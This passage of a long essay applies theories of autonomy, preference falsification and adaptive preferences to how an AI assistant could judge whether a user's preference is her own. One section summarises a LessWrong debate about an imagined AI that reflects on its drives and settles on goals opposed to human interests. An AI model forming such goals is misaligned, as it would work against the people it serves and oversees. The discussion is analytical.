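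The comparison shows how reflection can end, but it may not show why the result has authority. Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a desire about a desire is just another desire. If Lena wants to work late and also wants not to want it, she has a conflict, and it isn't obvious why the second desire should count as more her own than the first. Watson suggested looking at what a person judges to be worth doing. That seems closer to what people mean when they call a preference their own, but Lena could have learned her judgements from her colleagues as easily as her desires.

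A person's second-order attitude is sometimes more conformist than the preference it concerns. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has learned from everyone around him that this is theft, and he is ashamed that he can't bring himself to turn Jim in. A test based on endorsement would discount his sympathy for Jim, which he disapproves of, and count the attitude he picked up from a slave-owning society. Lena's case could be similar if she still wants to go home at five but has learned at the firm to despise that wish. An assistant that relied on her approval would then help her colleagues override the one preference they had failed to change.

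Frankfurt thought it doesn't matter where a person's second-order desires come from, as long as she identifies with what moves her. Gerald Dworkin disagreed. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. He also requires *procedural independence*, meaning that nobody has subverted the person's reflection by, for example, hypnosis, manipulation or coercive persuasion.

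Dworkin's emphasis on a capacity helps with preferences that Lena has never thought about. She doesn't need to have approved of liking espresso, as long as she could reconsider it and act on her conclusion. But the capacity belongs to her and not to any single preference, so the assistant can't use it to decide how much weight to give her preference for long hours. Procedural independence is meant to exclude approval that someone else has planted. To apply it, the assistant has to look at how she came to approve of a preference and decide which influences subverted her reflection and which only informed it.

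Developers have to decide how far an assistant should look into the reasons behind what a user says she wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the document that guides the training of its model Claude (announced in Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, 2026), addresses this in general terms. It distinguishes helpfulness from naive instruction-following or pleasing the user, and says helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". It also asks Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. Care for Lena's deep interests would be a reason for an assistant to mention that her ranking changed after she joined the firm, while respect for her as an adult would be a reason to leave the conclusion to her. The assistant could do both by telling her what it had noticed and asking what she made of it.

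### How she came to have it

John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) makes the origin of a desire part of the test. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three things are true:

1. She didn't resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
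3. Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The assistant could run a version of this test by showing Lena a history of her year. The history might start with a message from her first week about wanting her evenings free, then show the month when she began staying for the late meetings and the first time she described a colleague who left at five as not serious. The assistant would ask whether she would have tried to stop this change if she had seen it happening. She might say that she was growing up and learning what the work was about. Or she might be appalled, particularly by the remark about her colleague.

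This requires the assistant to have a record of how the preference formed as well as the preference itself. Lena's assistant has a few remarks from before she joined the firm, which is more than most systems that learn from ratings have about their raters. But a developer that lets new preferences overwrite old ones in a user's profile deletes this information. The assistant also has to choose which events to include in the history, and starting with her lonely first month at the firm might lead Lena to a different answer.

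The process may also have changed the standards Lena uses to judge it. When she arrived, she would have resisted becoming someone who sneers at people for going home. A year later she may see nothing to resist. Christman's second condition deals with influences that prevent reflection, but Lena's colleagues may have changed what she admires while leaving her able to reflect. Relying on the judgment she would have made when she arrived isn't obviously fairer, because she knew less about the work then. Parents often say they couldn't have understood beforehand what having children would mean to them, and few people think this makes their love for their children inauthentic.

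The test can also reject preferences that seem to be a person's own. Imagine a pianist whose father made her practise by threatening to burn her books. She would have resisted this if she could, and still resents it, but she now loves the piano and has built her life around it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman moved to a condition that handles this case better. He asks whether the person would feel alienated from the trait if she reflected on how she came to have it. The pianist wouldn't feel alienated from her love of the piano, even though she resents how her father made her practise.

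Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) focuses on what the process did to a person's powers of judgement. He imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard and, through years of her own choices, has come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean, who wants more publications, secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann, works the same hours and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of living this way.

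Ann and Beth would give the same answers to any question about what they want now and whether they approve of it. But Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. Beth had no chance to consider her new values before she had them, and in Mele's story she can't get rid of them. An assistant that considered only their present attitudes could not tell the two women apart.

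Lena's colleagues are not brainwashers, but they could have influenced her in several ways. The table gives likely verdicts on four of them.

| How she came to like long hours | Would she have resisted the process? | Did it bypass her judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues showed her their projects, and the work interested her | Probably not | No |
| Her colleagues exaggerated how quickly people on the track get promoted | Probably, if she had known | No, but it gave her judgement false information |
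| She stayed for late meetings until going home early felt strange | It depends how she feels about drifting | Partly |
| Someone hypnotised her without her knowledge | Almost certainly | Yes |

The third row is likely to be the most common and the hardest to judge. People form habits without deciding to, and in Mauter and Liljeholm's gambling experiments they copied choices that carried no useful information. If every influence of this kind bypasses a person's judgement, then much of ordinary character is inauthentic. Mele's story suggests a less drastic view, that bypassing matters most when the person can't undo the result. If Lena notices the habit, considers dropping it and decides to keep it, she has used her judgement, even though the habit formed first.

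This view has trouble with childhood. A small child has few capacities for parents to bypass, so on a strict reading nothing they teach her counts as bypassing. Yet parents can raise a child so that she can never question what they taught her, and that looks more like what happened to Beth than most of what colleagues do to one another.

### Convictions one would not have had elsewhere

Lena may pass both historical tests and still be troubled that she would have preferred shorter hours, and been just as sure, if most of her colleagues had worked them. G. A. Cohen described a similar worry in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a young philosopher he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He came to accept the distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true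 because of how the world is. He noticed that most people of his generation who went to Harvard rejected it. Nobody had lied to him or bypassed his judgement, and he had arguments for his view. But the Harvard students knew those arguments too, and having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

Learning where a belief came from can undermine it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which someone believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers she has taken a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any reason to hold it, because the process that produced it had nothing to do with whether it was true. If every social influence were like this pill, people would have to give up most of what they think.

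Katia Vavova argues in "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) that not every influence is like the pill. She calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. She holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of that belief, to think they are mistaken. Discovering an irrelevant influence can supply such a reason, as with the pill, but doesn't always. If a woman learned about evolution only because her parents happened to move to a town with a good school, luck explains her belief, but it doesn't suggest that the school taught her something false.

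An invented example shows how this would work for Lena. Suppose that long hours are good for people like her at half of the firms where everyone works them, and bad for them at the other half. If 90 per cent of newcomers come to like long hours at both sorts of firm, then the fact that Lena likes them says nothing about which sort she joined, and the chance that they are good for her stays at 50 per cent. But suppose that at the bad firms only 30 per cent come to like them, because the rest get ill or bored. Then the chance that long hours are good for her, given that she likes them, is

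$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75.$$

In both versions, her colleagues caused her preference, and she might have wanted something else at another firm. The test under Vavova's principle is whether people would have come to like long hours just as much if long hours were bad for them. To estimate that, the assistant needs data about other newcomers, including those who left, and a measure of how they fared that isn't based only on what they came to like.

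The independence requirement also limits how much Lena can doubt. She can question what she learned at the firm using what she knows about sleep, friendship and money. But if she sets aside everything other people have taught her, she has no way to judge whether she is mistaken, and so no independent reason to think she is. This refines the earlier point that an AI can't discount every preference with social causes.

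All of this concerns beliefs, and a preference isn't true or false. But the principle applies directly when a preference rests on a belief. If Lena wants long hours because she thinks that people on that track learn faster, the assistant can check whether they do. But if a man from Naples likes strong coffee and would have liked weak coffee had he grown up in Ohio, his preference can't be mistaken. The same is true of some standards, such as the rules of etiquette. Dale and Saad point out that nobody could debunk those rules by showing that a different history would have produced different ones, because people's attitudes settle what the rules are. If Lena mainly likes doing what those around her do, learning that she would have kept other hours at another firm shouldn't trouble her.

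### What she would want after ideal reflection

The remaining tests replace Lena's actual attitudes with those she would have under better conditions. Gabriel's suggestion about what a rational and well-informed person would want is a simple version. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the most ambitious. It proposes that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should aim at what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were.

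Suppose a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky would say that the man's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, and a friend who knew where the diamond was would hand him box B. *Extrapolating* a volition means working out what a person would want after many such corrections, including corrections to his values. *Coherent* means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough.

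This procedure includes social influence, even though a person who knew more and thought more clearly would presumably rely less on other people's opinions. Yudkowsky added that the imagined people should have "grown up farther together". He didn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. Real people develop by interacting with others, and he hoped that including those interactions would capture the social forces that make people kinder. On this account, social influence is part of what makes an extrapolated wish worth following.

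For Lena, the result then depends on who is around her as she reflects. If the AI imagines ten more years of reflection among her colleagues, she may become wiser and better informed and still love long hours, but with her university friends she may conclude that she wasted her twenties. The idea of knowing more doesn't determine which group she should be with, the order in which she should learn things, or which version of a cleverer Lena would still be Lena, because there is no standard way to extend a person's knowledge and intelligence.

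Agreement is also less reassuring when the people in the extrapolation influence one another. An extrapolated society could converge through conformist transmission alone, as Lena's firm did in the earlier example, and an AI that saw only the agreement might mistake it for a shared discovery. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI extrapolate people's wishes as they would want them extrapolated, so people could ask it to leave out mere copying. But they might not ask, and their view of what counts as mere copying would come from the same reflection.

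Nobody can carry out this procedure. An assistant could only approximate it by telling Lena relevant facts, such as how people at the two firms feel after five years, and giving her time to think. This version is useful, and she can still disagree. As the assistant adds corrections she has never made, its conclusions about what she wants depend less on her agreement and more on the designers' idea of a better Lena.

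### Reflecting alone and reflecting with friends

A dispute on the forum LessWrong was about whether people can work out their own values without anticipating what their friends will think. It arose in the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), which defends the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Raemon had described an imaginary AI that notices conflicts among its drives, reflects on them, and arrives at its own goals, which oppose human interests. The commenter 1a3orn replied that this resembles a flattering story people tell about themselves, in which they look inward, find out which of their values matter most, and make the rest consistent with them.

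According to 1a3orn, friends and surroundings dominate almost every step of the real process by which a person's values change. Her social circle determines which of her conflicts she notices and suggests ways to resolve them. Before she changes a value, she thinks, partly unconsciously, about who will accept the change and who won't. People already explain other people's values by looking at their friends, and 1a3orn proposes that they explain their own values the same way. On this view, anyone who believes she is discovering facts about herself is deceiving herself. 1a3orn called these remarks speculative and wasn't sure how far to believe them.

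Raemon accepted much of this as a description of people. Another commenter in *The title is reasonable* accepted most of it but asked about Jeremy Bentham, who concluded in the eighteenth century that animal suffering matters morally and that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality. It is hard to believe he reached these views by predicting what would please his acquaintances. The commenter suggested that people differ in how much conflicts among their values bother them, whatever those around them think. The commenter also drew a comparison with the history of science, where a social account of progress would be mostly right but would leave out something very important.

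Bentham's case is stronger than the comment suggests. He wrote at length against the punishment of homosexuality but didn't publish those writings in his lifetime. He seems to have anticipated how people would react, and to have let that affect what he published without changing his mind. But his method of reasoning came partly from others. He credited earlier writers with the principle that laws should serve the general happiness, though he was unusual in how far he was prepared to follow it.

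The two sides may therefore be talking about different kinds of dependence. People, including Bentham, get most of the values, arguments and examples they reflect with from others. It doesn't follow that the approval they expect from others determines what they conclude. 1a3orn's comment doesn't distinguish these two claims, and the evidence for the first is much better. If the second were true of everyone, no test based on reflection could separate a person's own preferences from their group's, and idealising the reflection wouldn't help.

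An assistant could test whether Lena's preference is her own by suggesting that she discuss the two job offers with her colleagues, her sister, and a friend who works in another field, and then see whether she reaches the same conclusion each time. If her conclusion changes depending on whom she talks to, she seems to be anticipating their approval, although each person may also have told her something new. If she reaches the same conclusion with all of them, or holds it even though none of them likes it, it is more likely to be her own.

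The commenters disagreed more about AI than about people. 1a3orn expected that an AI's values would also depend on its surroundings and might partly reflect those of the people controlling it. Raemon doubted this because an AI lacks the social instincts that make people care what others think. Any resemblance, in Raemon's view, would come from imitating human text. If Raemon is right, an AI that tried to work out Lena's values by reflecting as she would might leave out the part that depends on other people, unless its designers put it in.

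### Grounding values in evolved human nature

A recent proposal would use evolutionary psychology to identify human values instead of extrapolating them. On this view, natural selection gave people shared moral intuitions and ways of feeling, which scientists can study like any other feature of a species. An AI learning human values should aim at what nearly everyone has in common. The proposal is meant as a firmer starting definition than coherent extrapolated volition, because it refers to something that already exists. It leaves some room for reflection because, on this account, willingness to reconsider one's values is itself an evolved human trait.

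The definition does not rank outcomes on which people differ, so it gives only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. It would rank Lena alive above Lena dead, and probably Lena with friends above Lena without any. It is unlikely to rank long hours against shorter ones, since people have been content with each. This seriously limits its use to the assistant, because most of the choices people need help with are of this sort.

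The proposal allows for some variation between groups. People might have an evolved tendency to value social cohesion more if their society was in danger while they were growing up. The shared human value would then be this conditional rule, which would produce different values in safe and dangerous places. The author gives a similar account of fear. People seem ready to learn very quickly from those around them which snakes to fear, rather than being born afraid of particular ones.

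This allowance could bring back, as conditions, the group differences that the definition was meant to exclude. If evolution also gave people a tendency to want what their group wants, as Byrnes's account of approval would suggest, then "want long hours if the people around you do" may be as much a part of human nature as the fear of snakes. Lena's preference would then follow from a shared human value together with the facts about her firm. The opposite preference at another firm would follow in the same way, and so would many cruel customs. A designer would still have to decide which conditional rules to respect, without an answer from the theory of evolution.

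One critic of the proposal pointed out that evolved values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, so copying them into an AI might be dangerous. The same critic doubted that shared genes imply shared values, given that people have different blood types, and noted that populations often divide nearly in half on political questions. Another critic thought evolved values would need extrapolating anyway, because people now face situations their ancestors never did.

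A deeper objection is that the evolutionary origin of values is a reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad examine *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which claim that natural selection shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped them leave descendants, regardless of moral truth. If so, evolved values are in the same position as the belief about baobab trees. Some versions of the argument cover all moral values, while others cover only some. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for instance, argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good.

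Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are very controversial, and that those covering everything are the least plausible. The proposal's author would not be much troubled by them anyway, because he sets aside moral truth and treats alignment as an engineering problem with all of humanity as the customers. That reply protects the proposal from debunking but leaves it without a reason to prefer evolved values to learned ones. If the aim is only to give customers what they want, the preferences Lena learned at the firm count along with those she inherited.

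### When the tests disagree

Suppose Lena approves of her liking for long hours but, when she looks back at the year, wishes she had resisted it. She passes Frankfurt's test but fails Christman's. Philosophers haven't agreed on which theory is right, and if the assistant used the one that seemed most convincing, it would be imposing that choice on the millions of people it advises.

How much this matters depends partly on what the AI can do. Dale and Saad think the right target for alignment may vary with context. There may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only her, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on one person's whims. The same reasoning suggests a light test of authenticity for Lena's assistant, which she can correct or ignore, and a stricter test for a system whose effects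 she couldn't reverse.

Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. A moral parliament is a way of acting under moral uncertainty in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates bargain over what to do. An assistant could treat the tests of authenticity similarly, most simply by averaging their results.

In the earlier model, a year at the firm moved Lena's private leaning towards long hours from −0.5 to 0.4. If the assistant credits a share $v$ of that change to her, then the leaning it should use is

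$$-0.5 + 0.9\,v.$$

This is positive only when $v$ is above about 0.56. An assistant that found the test Lena passes and the test she fails equally plausible would set $v$ at 0.5 and get −0.05, which slightly favours shorter hours. If it found the test she passes a little more plausible and set $v$ at 0.6, it would get 0.04 and favour long hours. When a small change of opinion about a philosophical theory reverses the ranking, the assistant has no good basis for presenting either job as what Lena really wants. It would do better to tell her that her two answers conflict and let her decide whether her approval today matters more to her than her regret about how it came about.

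## Hidden dissent and preferences adapted to constraint

Lena says what she wants, and nothing so far suggests that she is lying. Other people under pressure from a group hide what they want, and some stop wanting what the group prevents them from having. An AI can serve someone who hides a preference by finding out what it is. But someone whose preference has adapted to her circumstances may have no other preference to reveal, even in private. The AI's designers then have to decide how to treat the preference she sincerely reports.

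### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran studied hidden preferences in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He calls the preference a person conveys to others her *public preference*, and the one she would express without social pressure her *private preference*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the book's definition of *preference falsification*, which is selecting a public preference that differs from the private one. Someone who does this also misleads the people around her. If Lena's colleagues all praise long hours but privately hate them, each colleague's praise is part of why the others keep quiet.

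Kuran (1991) used this idea in *Now out of Never* to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. East Europeans who disliked their governments hid it, which made those governments look invincible. Early in 1990 Kuran had a polling institute ask East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year before, and about three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. Some officials seem to have understood how much depended on keeping this dissent hidden. The Czechoslovak government polled its citizens, but every issue of its bulletin of results carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to their friends.

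### One person's threshold

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a simple model of how a silent population can suddenly speak. A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must do something before she will do it too. Suppose ten people on a team at Lena's firm would all rather go home at six, and each would say so publicly if enough others had said so first. Two of them have a threshold of 1, and the other eight have thresholds from 2 to 9, one each. Nobody is willing to go first, so all ten stay silent.

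Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 1 gets a good offer from another firm. She has less to lose, so her threshold falls to 0 and she complains about the hours. Her complaint leads the colleague whose threshold is still 1 to complain too, their two complaints are enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If $n_t$ is the number of people who have spoken after $t$ rounds, and $F(n)$ is the number whose threshold is $n$ or lower, then

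$$n_{t+1} = F(n_t).$$

The process stops when $F(n) = n$. On the original team $F(0) = 0$, so nobody joins in. After the job offer, $F(0) = 1$, $F(1) = 2$, and so on up to $F(9) = 10$. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition that everyone in a group of $N$ joins in only if $F(L)$ is greater than $L$ for every number $L$ from 0 to $N-1$.

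An AI that learned only from public statements would conclude that one team accepts long hours and the other unanimously opposes them, although the teams differ by one step in one person's threshold. Granovetter makes the same point with two nearly identical crowds of a hundred people. Everybody riots in the first crowd, while in the second one person breaks a window and the rest look on. He imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker.

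Public dissent isn't even a rough guide to how ready people are to dissent. If all ten people on the team had a threshold of 1, they would be much readier to complain, on average, than a team with thresholds from 0 to 9. But none of them would complain, because each would be waiting for someone else to go first, whereas everyone on the team with thresholds from 0 to 9 would end up complaining.

Unanimous complaints can also mislead an AI. The person with a threshold of 9 may like long hours and have joined in because being the only holdout was awkward. A threshold depends on both what someone wants and what she fears, and Granovetter notes that two people with the same threshold may have different politics. Even with a complete record of who spoke when, an AI could not distinguish people who were keen to complain but frightened from people who were indifferent and had nothing to lose.

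Real people don't have such exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko let each person act with a probability that rises smoothly as others join in:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,m(T-L)}},$$

where $T$ is her threshold and $L$ is the share of the group that has already acted, both as percentages, and $m$ sets how closely she keeps to her threshold. With $m$ at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds only about 3 per cent of the time on average, but in groups of a hundred this was enough to remove most of the sensitivity to a single person. Someone sooner or later acts early and restarts a stalled process. If the silent team of ten followed this formula, the chance that somebody would speak up in the first round would be about one in four.

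This makes opposite results from nearly identical groups less likely than the original example suggests, but doesn't rule them out. Macy and Evtushenko agree with Granovetter that a group can get stuck in a state that doesn't match its members' preferences. In their formula, people who have acted can also change their minds and stop. But someone who has denounced a dictatorship can't easily take it back, so people living under one are less likely to speak up by accident.

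### Students who thought everyone else approved

Researchers call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most people privately hold one opinion and wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite. In a study of drinking at Princeton, Prentice and Miller (1993) asked students from all four years how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) report in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* that the students rated themselves less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. If the students were a fair sample and answered honestly, the average of their own ratings was the average student's actual comfort, so they had overestimated it. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another.

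An earlier study by Perkins and Berkowitz had students choose from a set of statements instead of using a scale. Almost two-thirds chose a moderate statement as their own view: getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than a fifth chose either of two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60 per cent said one of those two described the general attitude on campus.

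Schroeder and Prentice tested what happens when students learn about this mistake. In their first weeks at Princeton, 452 students watched a seven-minute video of social scenes involving alcohol and then talked for twenty minutes. Some groups discussed the evidence that students misjudge one another's views, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misjudgment reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, and those who had discussed responsible decisions reported 5.05. About a fifth of the students in each condition didn't drink, so the difference came from those who did.

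The result is only just statistically significant, and it relies on students' own reports. The researchers also reached only 143 of the original students, because an article about the project in the student newspaper forced them to stop collecting data.

It's unclear why the discussion worked. On an 11-point scale, the gap between students' own comfort with drinking and the comfort they attributed to the average student shrank from 0.78 to 0.25 over several months, but it shrank about as much among students who had only discussed responsible decisions. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the other students drank less because they had learned that support for heavy drinking wasn't unanimous, which made the norm easier to ignore. That fits Asch's finding that a single dissenter greatly reduces conformity.

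Not every study finds that students misjudge one another so badly. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* (2005), Henry Wechsler of Harvard found that only 29 per cent of students overestimated binge drinking on their campus, and that half of binge drinkers underestimated it. But Wechsler measured beliefs about how much other students drink, while Prentice and Miller measured beliefs about what other students approve of, which is harder to observe.

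### Husbands in Saudi Arabia

Married men in Saudi Arabia had a similar misperception, which affected whether women looked for work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and put them in sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average man knew half of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

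Half of the men, chosen at random, then learned how many in their session had agreed. Each man could take either an online gift card or a subscription for his wife to a mobile app that matches women with jobs. Among the men who weren't told the number, 23 per cent chose the app. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were told, and the increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives of men who were told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. Six per cent had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent of the other wives. The study was too small to show whether more wives got jobs.

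Bursztyn and colleagues also helped a survey company test the correction on women. The company offered about 300 women a day's work as interviewers, either by telephone from home or face to face in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Some first learned that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of these women, 33 per cent chose the mall job, compared with 18 per cent of those who weren't told.

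In the national survey, only 4 per cent of the men had a wife who worked outside the home. An AI that learned from these households' behaviour would probably infer that the husbands opposed their wives working. Most of the men could have given that impression without lying. Many said that they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and misperceptions were much larger among these men than among those who often discussed it.

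An AI can't learn everything people want from their agreement with one statement. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, found much the same underestimation of support for women's employment, but markedly different patterns on three questions about its effect on the family. A man could think women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to, or want her to only once their children are at school.

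### What private questions can recover

When people are hiding a preference, an anonymous survey may be enough to reveal it. If they don't trust the anonymity, researchers can use a *list experiment*. One random group sees a short list of political positions and each person reports only how many she supports. Another group sees the same list with a sensitive position added. The share who support the sensitive position is then

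$$\hat{s} = \bar{y}_{\text{long}} - \bar{y}_{\text{short}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the average numbers of positions supported. For example, if people support 2.1 of the positions on the short list and 2.9 on the long one, about 80 per cent support the addition. No respondent has revealed her view of it, unless she supports everything on the list or nothing. Bursztyn and colleagues tried this with part of their national sample and got 80 per cent, compared with 82 per cent from asking directly. So there was little sign that the men had adjusted their answers to please anyone.

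The protection makes the estimate less precise. If a thousand people answer a direct question and 80 per cent say yes, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If the same thousand take part in a list experiment instead, and the numbers they report have a standard deviation of 1, the margin is about 12 points.

A list experiment also gives results only for a group. If one at Lena's firm showed that 70 per cent of her colleagues would rather leave at six, her assistant still could not infer whether she would too. But it could infer that she had learned about long hours from people who were misreporting their own experience, which would make her preference weaker evidence about the job than it had seemed.

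These methods stop helping once people want what they used to pretend to want. Kuran argues that falsification distorts public discussion, which then changes private preferences. If nobody at the firm ever makes the case for going home at six, newcomers have fewer reasons to want it. Something like this may have happened at Princeton, where Prentice and Miller found that men's own attitudes to drinking moved towards the view they wrongly attributed to the average student. An anonymous survey would then have recorded their new attitudes quite accurately.

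### Sour grapes

Noura, a hypothetical 32-year-old in Riyadh, makes survey calls from home. At 20 she wanted to work in a hospital laboratory, but her father wouldn't allow it, and neither would her husband's family after she married. She now says, even to close friends, that she likes working at home and wouldn't enjoy a laboratory. She asks an AI careers assistant to find her something better paid. The assistant has to decide whether to show her jobs outside the home.

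Many women and men prefer to work at home, and Noura may simply be one of them. But her preference may also be an *adaptive preference*, meaning that limited options shaped it.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compares people whose preferences adapt to constraint to the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Wanting what one can't have is uncomfortable, and people may reduce the discomfort by ceasing to want it, without noticing. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is available, as the Stoics recommended, and from trying something and disliking it. He also says that if a person was free to choose either of two things, her preference for one didn't come from being unable to have the other.

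For Elster, then, Noura's preference is suspect if she stopped wanting laboratory work because she couldn't do it, but not if she tried it for a month and was bored. One sign of sour grapes is a quick reversal when the obstacle disappears. If her husband mentioned that he had no objection and she was asking about hospital jobs within days, she probably didn't have good reasons for giving up her old wish. But a hidden preference would reappear just as quickly, so she might have been hiding the wish all along.

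Elster argued against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A society could do well on that measure by giving people so little that they stopped wanting more. An AI system that measured its success by satisfied preferences would have the same problem.

### Judging the result by a standard of wellbeing

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum care less about how someone came to have a preference than about what her life is like. Sen describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect less, not that they were healthier, and he concluded that people's satisfaction with their lives is a poor measure of how they are doing. He would look instead at *capabilities*, the things a person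 is really able to do and be.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum lists the capabilities she thinks every society should guarantee to everyone, including bodily health, friendship, and the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. She doesn't think everyone has to use each one. If Noura could take a laboratory job tomorrow without losing her home or her family, and still chose to make calls from the kitchen, Nussbaum wouldn't object. If Noura couldn't, Nussbaum would say she lacks something she is entitled to, however content she is.

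This approach can lead to a different verdict from Elster's. Nussbaum mentions children who want to fly like birds and give up the idea as they get older. They have adapted to a constraint, but the change does them no harm. The fable of the fox is a poor fit for a woman brought up never to imagine earning her own money, because she has no lost wish to explain away. Nussbaum can still object that the woman has no money of her own.

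### Oppressive norms and autonomy

Noura's preference might also depend on a belief about what good wives do. On *relational* theories of autonomy, a person's relationships and social position affect whether she governs her own life. Some relational theorists claim only that oppression can damage abilities that autonomy requires, such as trusting one's own judgement. Natalie Stoljar makes a stronger claim in "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), that a preference can fail to be autonomous because of the norm it is based on.

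Stoljar draws on the sociologist Kristin Luker's interviews with women who had taken risks with contraception and become pregnant without planning to. Many had weighed the pros and cons, and one drawback was that planning for sex would mean admitting to being the kind of woman who expects it. Stoljar argues that these women could pass tests of endorsement and history, because they reflected on what they were doing and nobody had bypassed their judgement. But many feminists feel that the women weren't fully autonomous, and Stoljar thinks they are right, because the women had absorbed a false and oppressive norm about female respectability.

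If Noura stays at home because she believes that a decent wife doesn't work among strangers, Stoljar's view implies that her preference isn't autonomous, even if she has thought it over carefully and approves of it. To apply this view, the assistant would have to know which norm the preference is based on and whether that norm is false. Many people in Noura's life would disagree with the assistant's designers about whether it is false.

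Uma Narayan gives a different account of women like Noura in "Minds of Their Own" (2002). She complains that Western writers tend to imagine women in other cultures either as prisoners, who are forced to follow customs they hate, or as dupes, who follow customs because they accept them completely. She discusses a community of Sufi women in Delhi who live in seclusion and veil when they go out. They told an interviewer that the veil was uncomfortable and that seclusion had deprived them of education and freedom of movement, but they also valued the respect these practices brought them in their community. Narayan describes them as bargaining with patriarchy, a phrase she takes from Deniz Kandiyoti. They have to accept or reject the advantages and disadvantages together.

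On this reading, Noura knows what she is doing. If she works at home, her mother-in-law looks after the children, her husband sides with her in family arguments, and she still earns something. She might love the laboratory and still judge that it isn't worth losing these things. Narayan would treat her choice as autonomous if she is a normal adult and nobody is literally coercing her. An assistant would misunderstand Noura if it noted that she dislikes laboratories or concluded that she had been brainwashed.

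### Khader's criterion

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) offers a definition for people who have to decide when to intervene, such as development workers. A preference is inappropriately adaptive, in her sense, if three things are true:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
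3. She might change it if she examined it and lived under better conditions.

Khader intends "basic flourishing" to be vague enough for people from different cultures to agree on it. Working at home doesn't conflict with it, so Noura's preference isn't inappropriately adaptive as long as she has enough money, people to talk to, and access to a doctor. If she had also stopped seeing doctors because it meant asking permission to go out, and said she didn't mind, that preference might be inappropriately adaptive. Even then, Khader doesn't think outsiders may simply overrule her. They have a reason to ask her about it, and she may have an explanation they hadn't thought of.

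The table shows whether each account gives the assistant a reason to distrust Noura's preference, depending on what is behind it.

| Noura's situation | Elster | Nussbaum | Stoljar | Narayan | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She went off laboratories after her family ruled them out, but has money, friends and good health | Yes | Only if she still couldn't take such a job | Only if she has absorbed the family's norm | No | No |
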